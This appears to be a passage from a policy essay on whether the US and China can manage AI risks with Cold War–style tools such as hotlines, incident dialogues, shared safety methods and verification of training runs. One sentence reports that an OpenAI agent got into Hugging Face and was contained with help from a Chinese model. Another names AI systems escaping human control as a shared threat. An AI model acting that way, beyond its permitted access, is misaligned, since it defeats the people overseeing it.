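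A text-only line could reduce the problem. Freeman and McFarland endorse another of Ruhl's ideas, a line of this kind on which an official can acknowledge a message without replying to it. The US–Soviet hotline also began with text, which gave leaders time to read and think. The format would suit an AI warning because the other government mainly needs to receive it. But a text line would not ensure that a government believes the warning or sends one of its own.

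### Regular talks as an alternative

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren base their proposal on routine meetings instead of emergency calls. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that the two countries can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some benefit.

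In the proposed AI dialogue, the United States and China would agree on definitions, exchange information, set procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterwards. Technical officials and company representatives would join its subgroups. The dialogue would fill some of the gaps in the September 2026 announcement, such as the missing definition of an incident. It would also give officials practice in talking to each other before an emergency.

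The maritime talks have a Cold War counterpart in the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. According to a December 2023 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, existing US–China understandings already contain the mechanisms that made the US–Soviet agreement succeed. If so, the United States and China have the mechanisms but are not in the habit of using them when relations are bad.

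Politics has disrupted the maritime talks too. China cancelled them along with every other military channel after Pelosi's visit, according to Defense News' *US restarts third set of military-to-military talks with China* (2024). The working group met in December 2021 and not again until April 2024, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024). That gap of almost 28 months was about as long as the later one in the AI talks. The maritime group then met twice in 2025, as Ships & Ports reports in *US, China Hold Maritime Security Talks in Hawaii*. Its record suggests that routine talks can restart after a crisis, but not that they will be available during one.

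Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends placing an AI channel in civilian agencies because military channels may be especially vulnerable to political disputes. This might help, but China suspended civilian talks on climate in 2022 too.

Freeman and McFarland suggest a precedent from America's dealings with China. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration agreed to regular talks with the communist government, which it did not recognise. The talks continued until Kissinger visited China in 1971, despite hostility at least as deep as today's, perhaps partly because the two governments kept them quiet. The meetings may have been little more than "structured shouting matches", but some credit them with reducing the risk of war at several decisive moments.

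### Sharing safety technology

Cold War rivals could also help each other keep weapons safe. Kissinger and Allison write that the United States and the Soviet Union each feared rogue actors in the other country might seize a nuclear weapon. The two governments therefore discussed the danger and told each other about the practices and technologies they used against it. One American safeguard was the permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps a weapon from working without the right code.

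President Kennedy's June 1962 order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (The White House), confirms that the locks were American policy before the missile crisis. It committed the government to buying them for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those for allied forces. But it doesn't show that American officials explained the locks to Soviet scientists. Kissinger and Allison give no date or names for those exchanges, and they write of describing technology, not handing it over. The precedent is plausible, but too thinly documented to show what each side told the other or whether the exchanges made any weapon safer.

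A lock makes a bomb safer without making it more powerful, and that principle is still useful for AI. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to exchange methods for testing models and keeping them within safe environments. Some of these methods resemble locks in this way, but others might reveal what a model can do, which could help a rival improve its own.

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. The company let selected organisations use the model to protect their systems, but included no Chinese institutions, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Repairing open-source software, one of the two topics that Kimmel's former officials thought feasible, would not require giving China the model, because American companies could publish the repairs for Chinese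 users to install.

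## Where does the comparison break down?

The comparison is weakest for limits on AI itself. The 1972 agreements limited objects that satellites could count, and the two rivals were about equally strong, but neither condition fully holds for AI.

In Arab News, Jake Sullivan listed five ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons: verification, dual use, non-state threats, private developers, and uncertainty about how far the technology will advance. He still wanted talks to begin at once, partly because the nuclear rules had taken years to devise.

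### Verifying limits on AI

Sullivan writes that missiles and warheads give off signatures that instruments can detect, but that it is much harder to count algorithms or work out everything they can do. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that better instruments would not settle the matter, and begins with the test-ban talks of early 1963. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections would have settled some of the doubt that seismic data left, but they were also opportunities to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures, and the treaty they signed that August left out underground tests.

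Daley applies the lesson to an imaginary US–China agreement on training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Each country would declare in advance any run above a set amount of computing and let monitors follow it. The agreement would give both sides warning without capping what they could build. It would work roughly like this:

1. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips.
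2. A technical body under joint control would compare the records with chip inventories and other evidence.
3. If something did not match, the body would ask for access to the site.
4. The governments would respond to a serious breach with penalties they had agreed beforehand.

Large training clusters are easier to find than small underground tests because they contain thousands of chips and use a lot of power. But a single cluster may serve both a commercial product and an intelligence agency. To confirm that a training run stayed below the threshold, monitors might need to know how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The same information would show how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

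Better monitoring can make this conflict worse. Even summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and future AI systems might extract more from the stored data than anyone can today. A government that fears this will share less information, which leaves its rival less sure of compliance and more likely to demand further access. Daley wants systems that let the inspected country check what monitors have collected and kept, but it is still conjecture whether they would work against a hostile state.

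Safety tests raise a similar difficulty. In *MAD problem* (2026), an Economist article, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University notes that data for monitoring safety are hard to separate from data that help build AI. The article suggests that both countries could use the same tests and each keep its own results private. That would protect secrets, but neither government would learn whether the other's models had passed.

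Cold War negotiators faced the same conflict between inspection and secrecy, and some of them exploited it. Wu recounts in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* that Kissinger added on-site inspections to SALT proposals he wanted Moscow to reject, knowing it would never accept inspections.

Limits on AI training raise two problems that have no close counterpart in counting missile launchers. First, a country could copy a secretly trained model as soon as it was finished, so discovering the violation a month later would give no useful warning. Second, computing power is an unstable measure of what a model can do. If training a dangerous model takes 100 units of computing and the rule bans runs that large, a new method that halves the requirement would let a country train the same model with 50 units without breaking the rule. Models can also gain abilities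 without a new training run, by computing for longer when they answer.

### Dual use, outsiders, companies and uncertainty

On dual use, Sullivan argues that the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear, whereas the same AI model can advance science and help to kill people. According to an analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, it is a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. On this view, AI is a general capability, and countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories, talent and energy.

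This does not rule out every limit, because chips and factories can be counted. But a cap on computing power would restrict medicine and commerce along with weapons, so each country would give up far more than it would under a cap on missiles. Biological weapons may be a closer precedent. Daley points out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system, partly because of disputes over commercial secrets. He places AI computing between missile silos and biotechnology.

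Threats from terrorists and from AI systems that escape human control should make agreement easier, because neither government wants either one. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Xiao adds that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain an OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face.

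That openness also causes conflict. Anyone can download most Chinese models for free, which American officials see as a particular risk, according to *MAD problem*. Keeping powerful AI from terrorists might therefore require Chinese companies to stop publishing their best models, while American companies that already keep theirs closed would have to change much less.

Sullivan's fourth difference is that many competing companies, not the government, drive AI development in the United States. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that leading laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. Perry World House considers this obstacle real but often overstated. Because AI has commercial origins, some of its standards and testing practices are already public, and negotiators can refer to them more easily than to secret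 military programmes. Governments can also bind companies by law, as Daley's scheme assumes.

Experts disagree about whether AI will take decades to spread or lead to superintelligence within a few years. Sullivan writes that with nuclear weapons, governments basically knew what they were dealing with. Perry World House replies that what matters for risk reduction is how fast armed forces can absorb AI, and that this takes years. This is a good answer for weapons that need new training and doctrine, but a weaker one for models that can find software flaws as soon as someone runs them.

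Uncertainty may even help negotiators. Daley thinks monitoring is most plausible when neither country can be sure that a temporary lead will last. If American leaders believed that the first country to build superintelligence would stay ahead for good, they would have little reason to warn China. Some American leaders seem close to believing this. *MAD problem* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in April 2026, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." It also reports that Chinese experts tend to see AI as a source of economic growth, more like nuclear power than a nuclear weapon.

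### Bargaining from behind

The remaining differences concern the rivals. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith as long as it thinks it can catch up. McGuire led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and was earlier the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He writes that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He adds that China never had a Cuban missile crisis to give its leaders a visceral sense of responsibility for preventing catastrophe.

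Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, McGuire estimated that the United States led China in AI by eight months. He saw three ways to change China's position. The United States could let China catch up and hope that it kept its promises, wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing, or close the loopholes in American export controls and widen the lead to 18 or 24 months. He preferred the third because he expected a wider lead to make China want limits on American AI badly enough to accept limits on its own. He also expected China to comply, for fear that superior American models would expose any cheating.

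Chinese authors confirm much of what McGuire reports about Beijing's attitude. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, explains that China has often seen nuclear arms control as a tool the superpowers used to restrain it. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to draw China into the Limited Test Ban Treaty before China had the bomb. When China signed a comprehensive ban in 1996, it had conducted 45 tests and the United States 1,050, so the ban locked in China's technical disadvantage. Jiang (2026), in *What is nuclear order?*, writes that China long regarded the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an instrument of "US-Soviet hegemony".

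These examples also show that China has accepted limits while it was behind. Jiang explains that China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after concluding that the spread of nuclear weapons threatened its development and that staying out would damage its reputation. Both treaties included many other countries, which may have made them easier to accept than a bargain with Washington alone.

China has had nuclear crises too, although it experienced them differently. Wu lists American threats during the Korean War and during two crises over Taiwan, and a Soviet threat during the 1969 border conflict. The American threats in Korea led Chinese leaders to seek their own bomb. A government white paper still said China was "compelled" to make that choice, according to UTS (2025), an Australian university's analysis. McGuire also exaggerates the Cuban crisis's effect when he says US–Russian nuclear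 talks had produced nothing substantive before it. By then the superpowers had paused testing for almost three years and signed the Antarctic Treaty.

### Parity or pressure?

McGuire's plan would widen the gap between the United States and China, but Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their strategic arsenals only when the gap between them had nearly closed. *Before parity*, an essay China Books Review published shortly before the Beijing summit, concludes from this history that credible talks on controlling AI will have to wait until China has comparable capabilities. Wu's study of the US–Soviet talks offers some support, since he writes that power became unbalanced and arms control declined after 2002.

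A possible reply comes from the 1980s, when President Reagan offered not to deploy medium-range missiles in Europe if Moscow destroyed its own. Moscow refused, and at the end of 1983 NATO went ahead with deployment in Germany. Four years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating all their land-based missiles of this kind.

Pressure did come before that treaty, but it first led the Soviet delegation to walk out. Wu dates the breakthrough to Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival as Soviet leader. Gorbachev stopped insisting that the talks cover British and French missiles and later agreed to destroy the entire class. The deployment may still have helped by giving Washington something to trade. But by then the superpowers were roughly equal, and their next treaty set the same ceilings for both, 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles. This record does not show that a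 country with a large lead can push a weaker one into a treaty.

McGuire's plan also has a problem on the American side, because it would require the United States to widen its lead and then accept limits on its own AI. A wider lead would give China more reason to seek those limits but the United States less reason to accept them. Daley notes that a country expecting to fall behind may welcome monitoring, while a leader confident of a lasting advantage has no incentive to take part.

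Kimmel writes that China "appears to be racing for nuclear parity" instead of negotiating from a weaker position, and calls this more recent precedent a stronger parallel to the AI race than Cold War arms control. Wu cites estimates that China had about 260 nuclear warheads in 2015 and 600 in 2025, and was building 320 new missile silos.

Zhao's *Practical Ways to Promote U.S.-China Arms Control Cooperation* (2020) explains why unequal arsenals made agreement so difficult. The United States then had about 3,800 active warheads and China probably fewer than 300, so Washington could not accept equal limits, though Beijing could. Modest American cuts would not have reassured China either, because it feared that American missile defences could stop the few weapons that survived a first strike. Zhao suggested counting more types of missile together. The United States had far more strategic systems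 and China had more land-based medium-range missiles, so their combined launcher totals were similar. A similar package for AI is hard to envisage because the United States leads in both models and computing power. McGuire expected China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026.

Kimmel's parallel assumes that China wants parity, which Chinese authors dispute. Jiang says China keeps a limited nuclear force and stays out of arms races. Wu writes that Chinese strategists worry about whether their weapons would survive an attack, and he urges Washington to accept that each country is vulnerable to the other. If he is right, China might discuss nuclear risks before it matches the American arsenal. But AI has no obvious equivalent of a small force that can survive and retaliate, so a country behind in AI cannot easily know when it has enough.

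### Export controls and trust

Chinese specialists generally expect pressure to backfire. Wu says that threatening to win an arms race strengthens Beijing's belief that arms control is a political weapon. He adds that an American attempt to shame China into nuclear talks in 2020 "went nowhere". Zhao, who works at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, wrote that Chinese leaders cannot be seen to start arms control talks under American pressure. In *MAD problem*, he links this caution to the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century, which left officials wary of deals that could slow China's development or lock it into second-tier status.

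The two governments may also disagree about whether trust or agreements should come first. Xiao (2026) writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency build trust, whereas China more often treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. Zhao (2024) reports in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy* that Chinese officials similarly said they wanted to stabilise political relations before taking on nuclear issues. If both descriptions are accurate, American supporters of confidence-building measures may underestimate how hard it is to persuade Beijing to accept them.

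Chip restrictions are the main test of this. Ahead of the September 2026 talks, Xiao recommended avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, but also criticised Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda. *MAD problem* cites people familiar with the Geneva talks who said Chinese officials there refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its chip controls. A complete refusal is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's recollection that the two sides identified critical areas of risk. China has kept talking since then, even after Washington tightened the controls in November 2026, but it has not yet had to decide whether to accept limits on its AI while the controls remain in force.

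### What could the two governments still agree on?

Kimmel surveyed seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, so the results give a rough idea of what experienced negotiators think is possible. Respondents gave each topic two scores from 1 to 5, one for how likely government talks were to make meaningful progress and one for how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

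The officials rated two topics above 50% feasibility, nuclear risk and repairing open-source software. This result is uncertain because there were only seven officials, so one changed answer could move a borderline topic across that line. All of them were American, so their scores show what they expected of China, not what Beijing would accept. They also rated the chance of useful talks, which are easier to achieve than a signed agreement.

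Even a signed agreement may have little effect if the governments interpret it differently. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking "with the intent" of helping companies compete. Neither government trusted the other to judge intent, and the promise did not last. Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI could cause similar trouble because it might mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology from foreign threats.

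The steps Xiao lists as feasible are modest enough to avoid most of these problems. They include shared methods for testing models, named emergency contacts in each government, and cooperation on protecting children. None would require either country to slow its AI development.

Limits on military AI would be harder. McGuire supports the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons but calls nuclear use "likely a class of one", because he sees no other military capability in which both countries would willingly give up AI's advantages. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, gave this view some support in September 2026 when he wrote that AI had moved from a supporting to a key role on the battlefield.

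That same month, an American and a Chinese expert proposed going further in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to AsiaOne, Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang, the Chinese expert, would ban autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems and wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries don't use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

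Part of their proposal is close to McGuire's exception, because an attack on nuclear command systems could itself start a nuclear war. Protecting power grids and banks would go well beyond it. But a rule that a person must approve an attack would not stop either military from using AI to plan or carry it out. The Lima sentence allows similar uses, and Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute observed in February 2026 that both countries have shown signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems.

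Jiang warns that one country's automated cyber defences could respond to suspicious activity, and the other could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Requiring a person to approve each step would reduce that danger, but both militaries would give up speed, and a network could be left undefended for critical minutes. Such a rule would be even harder to verify than a limit on training runs, since a satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show whether anyone inside approved an attack.
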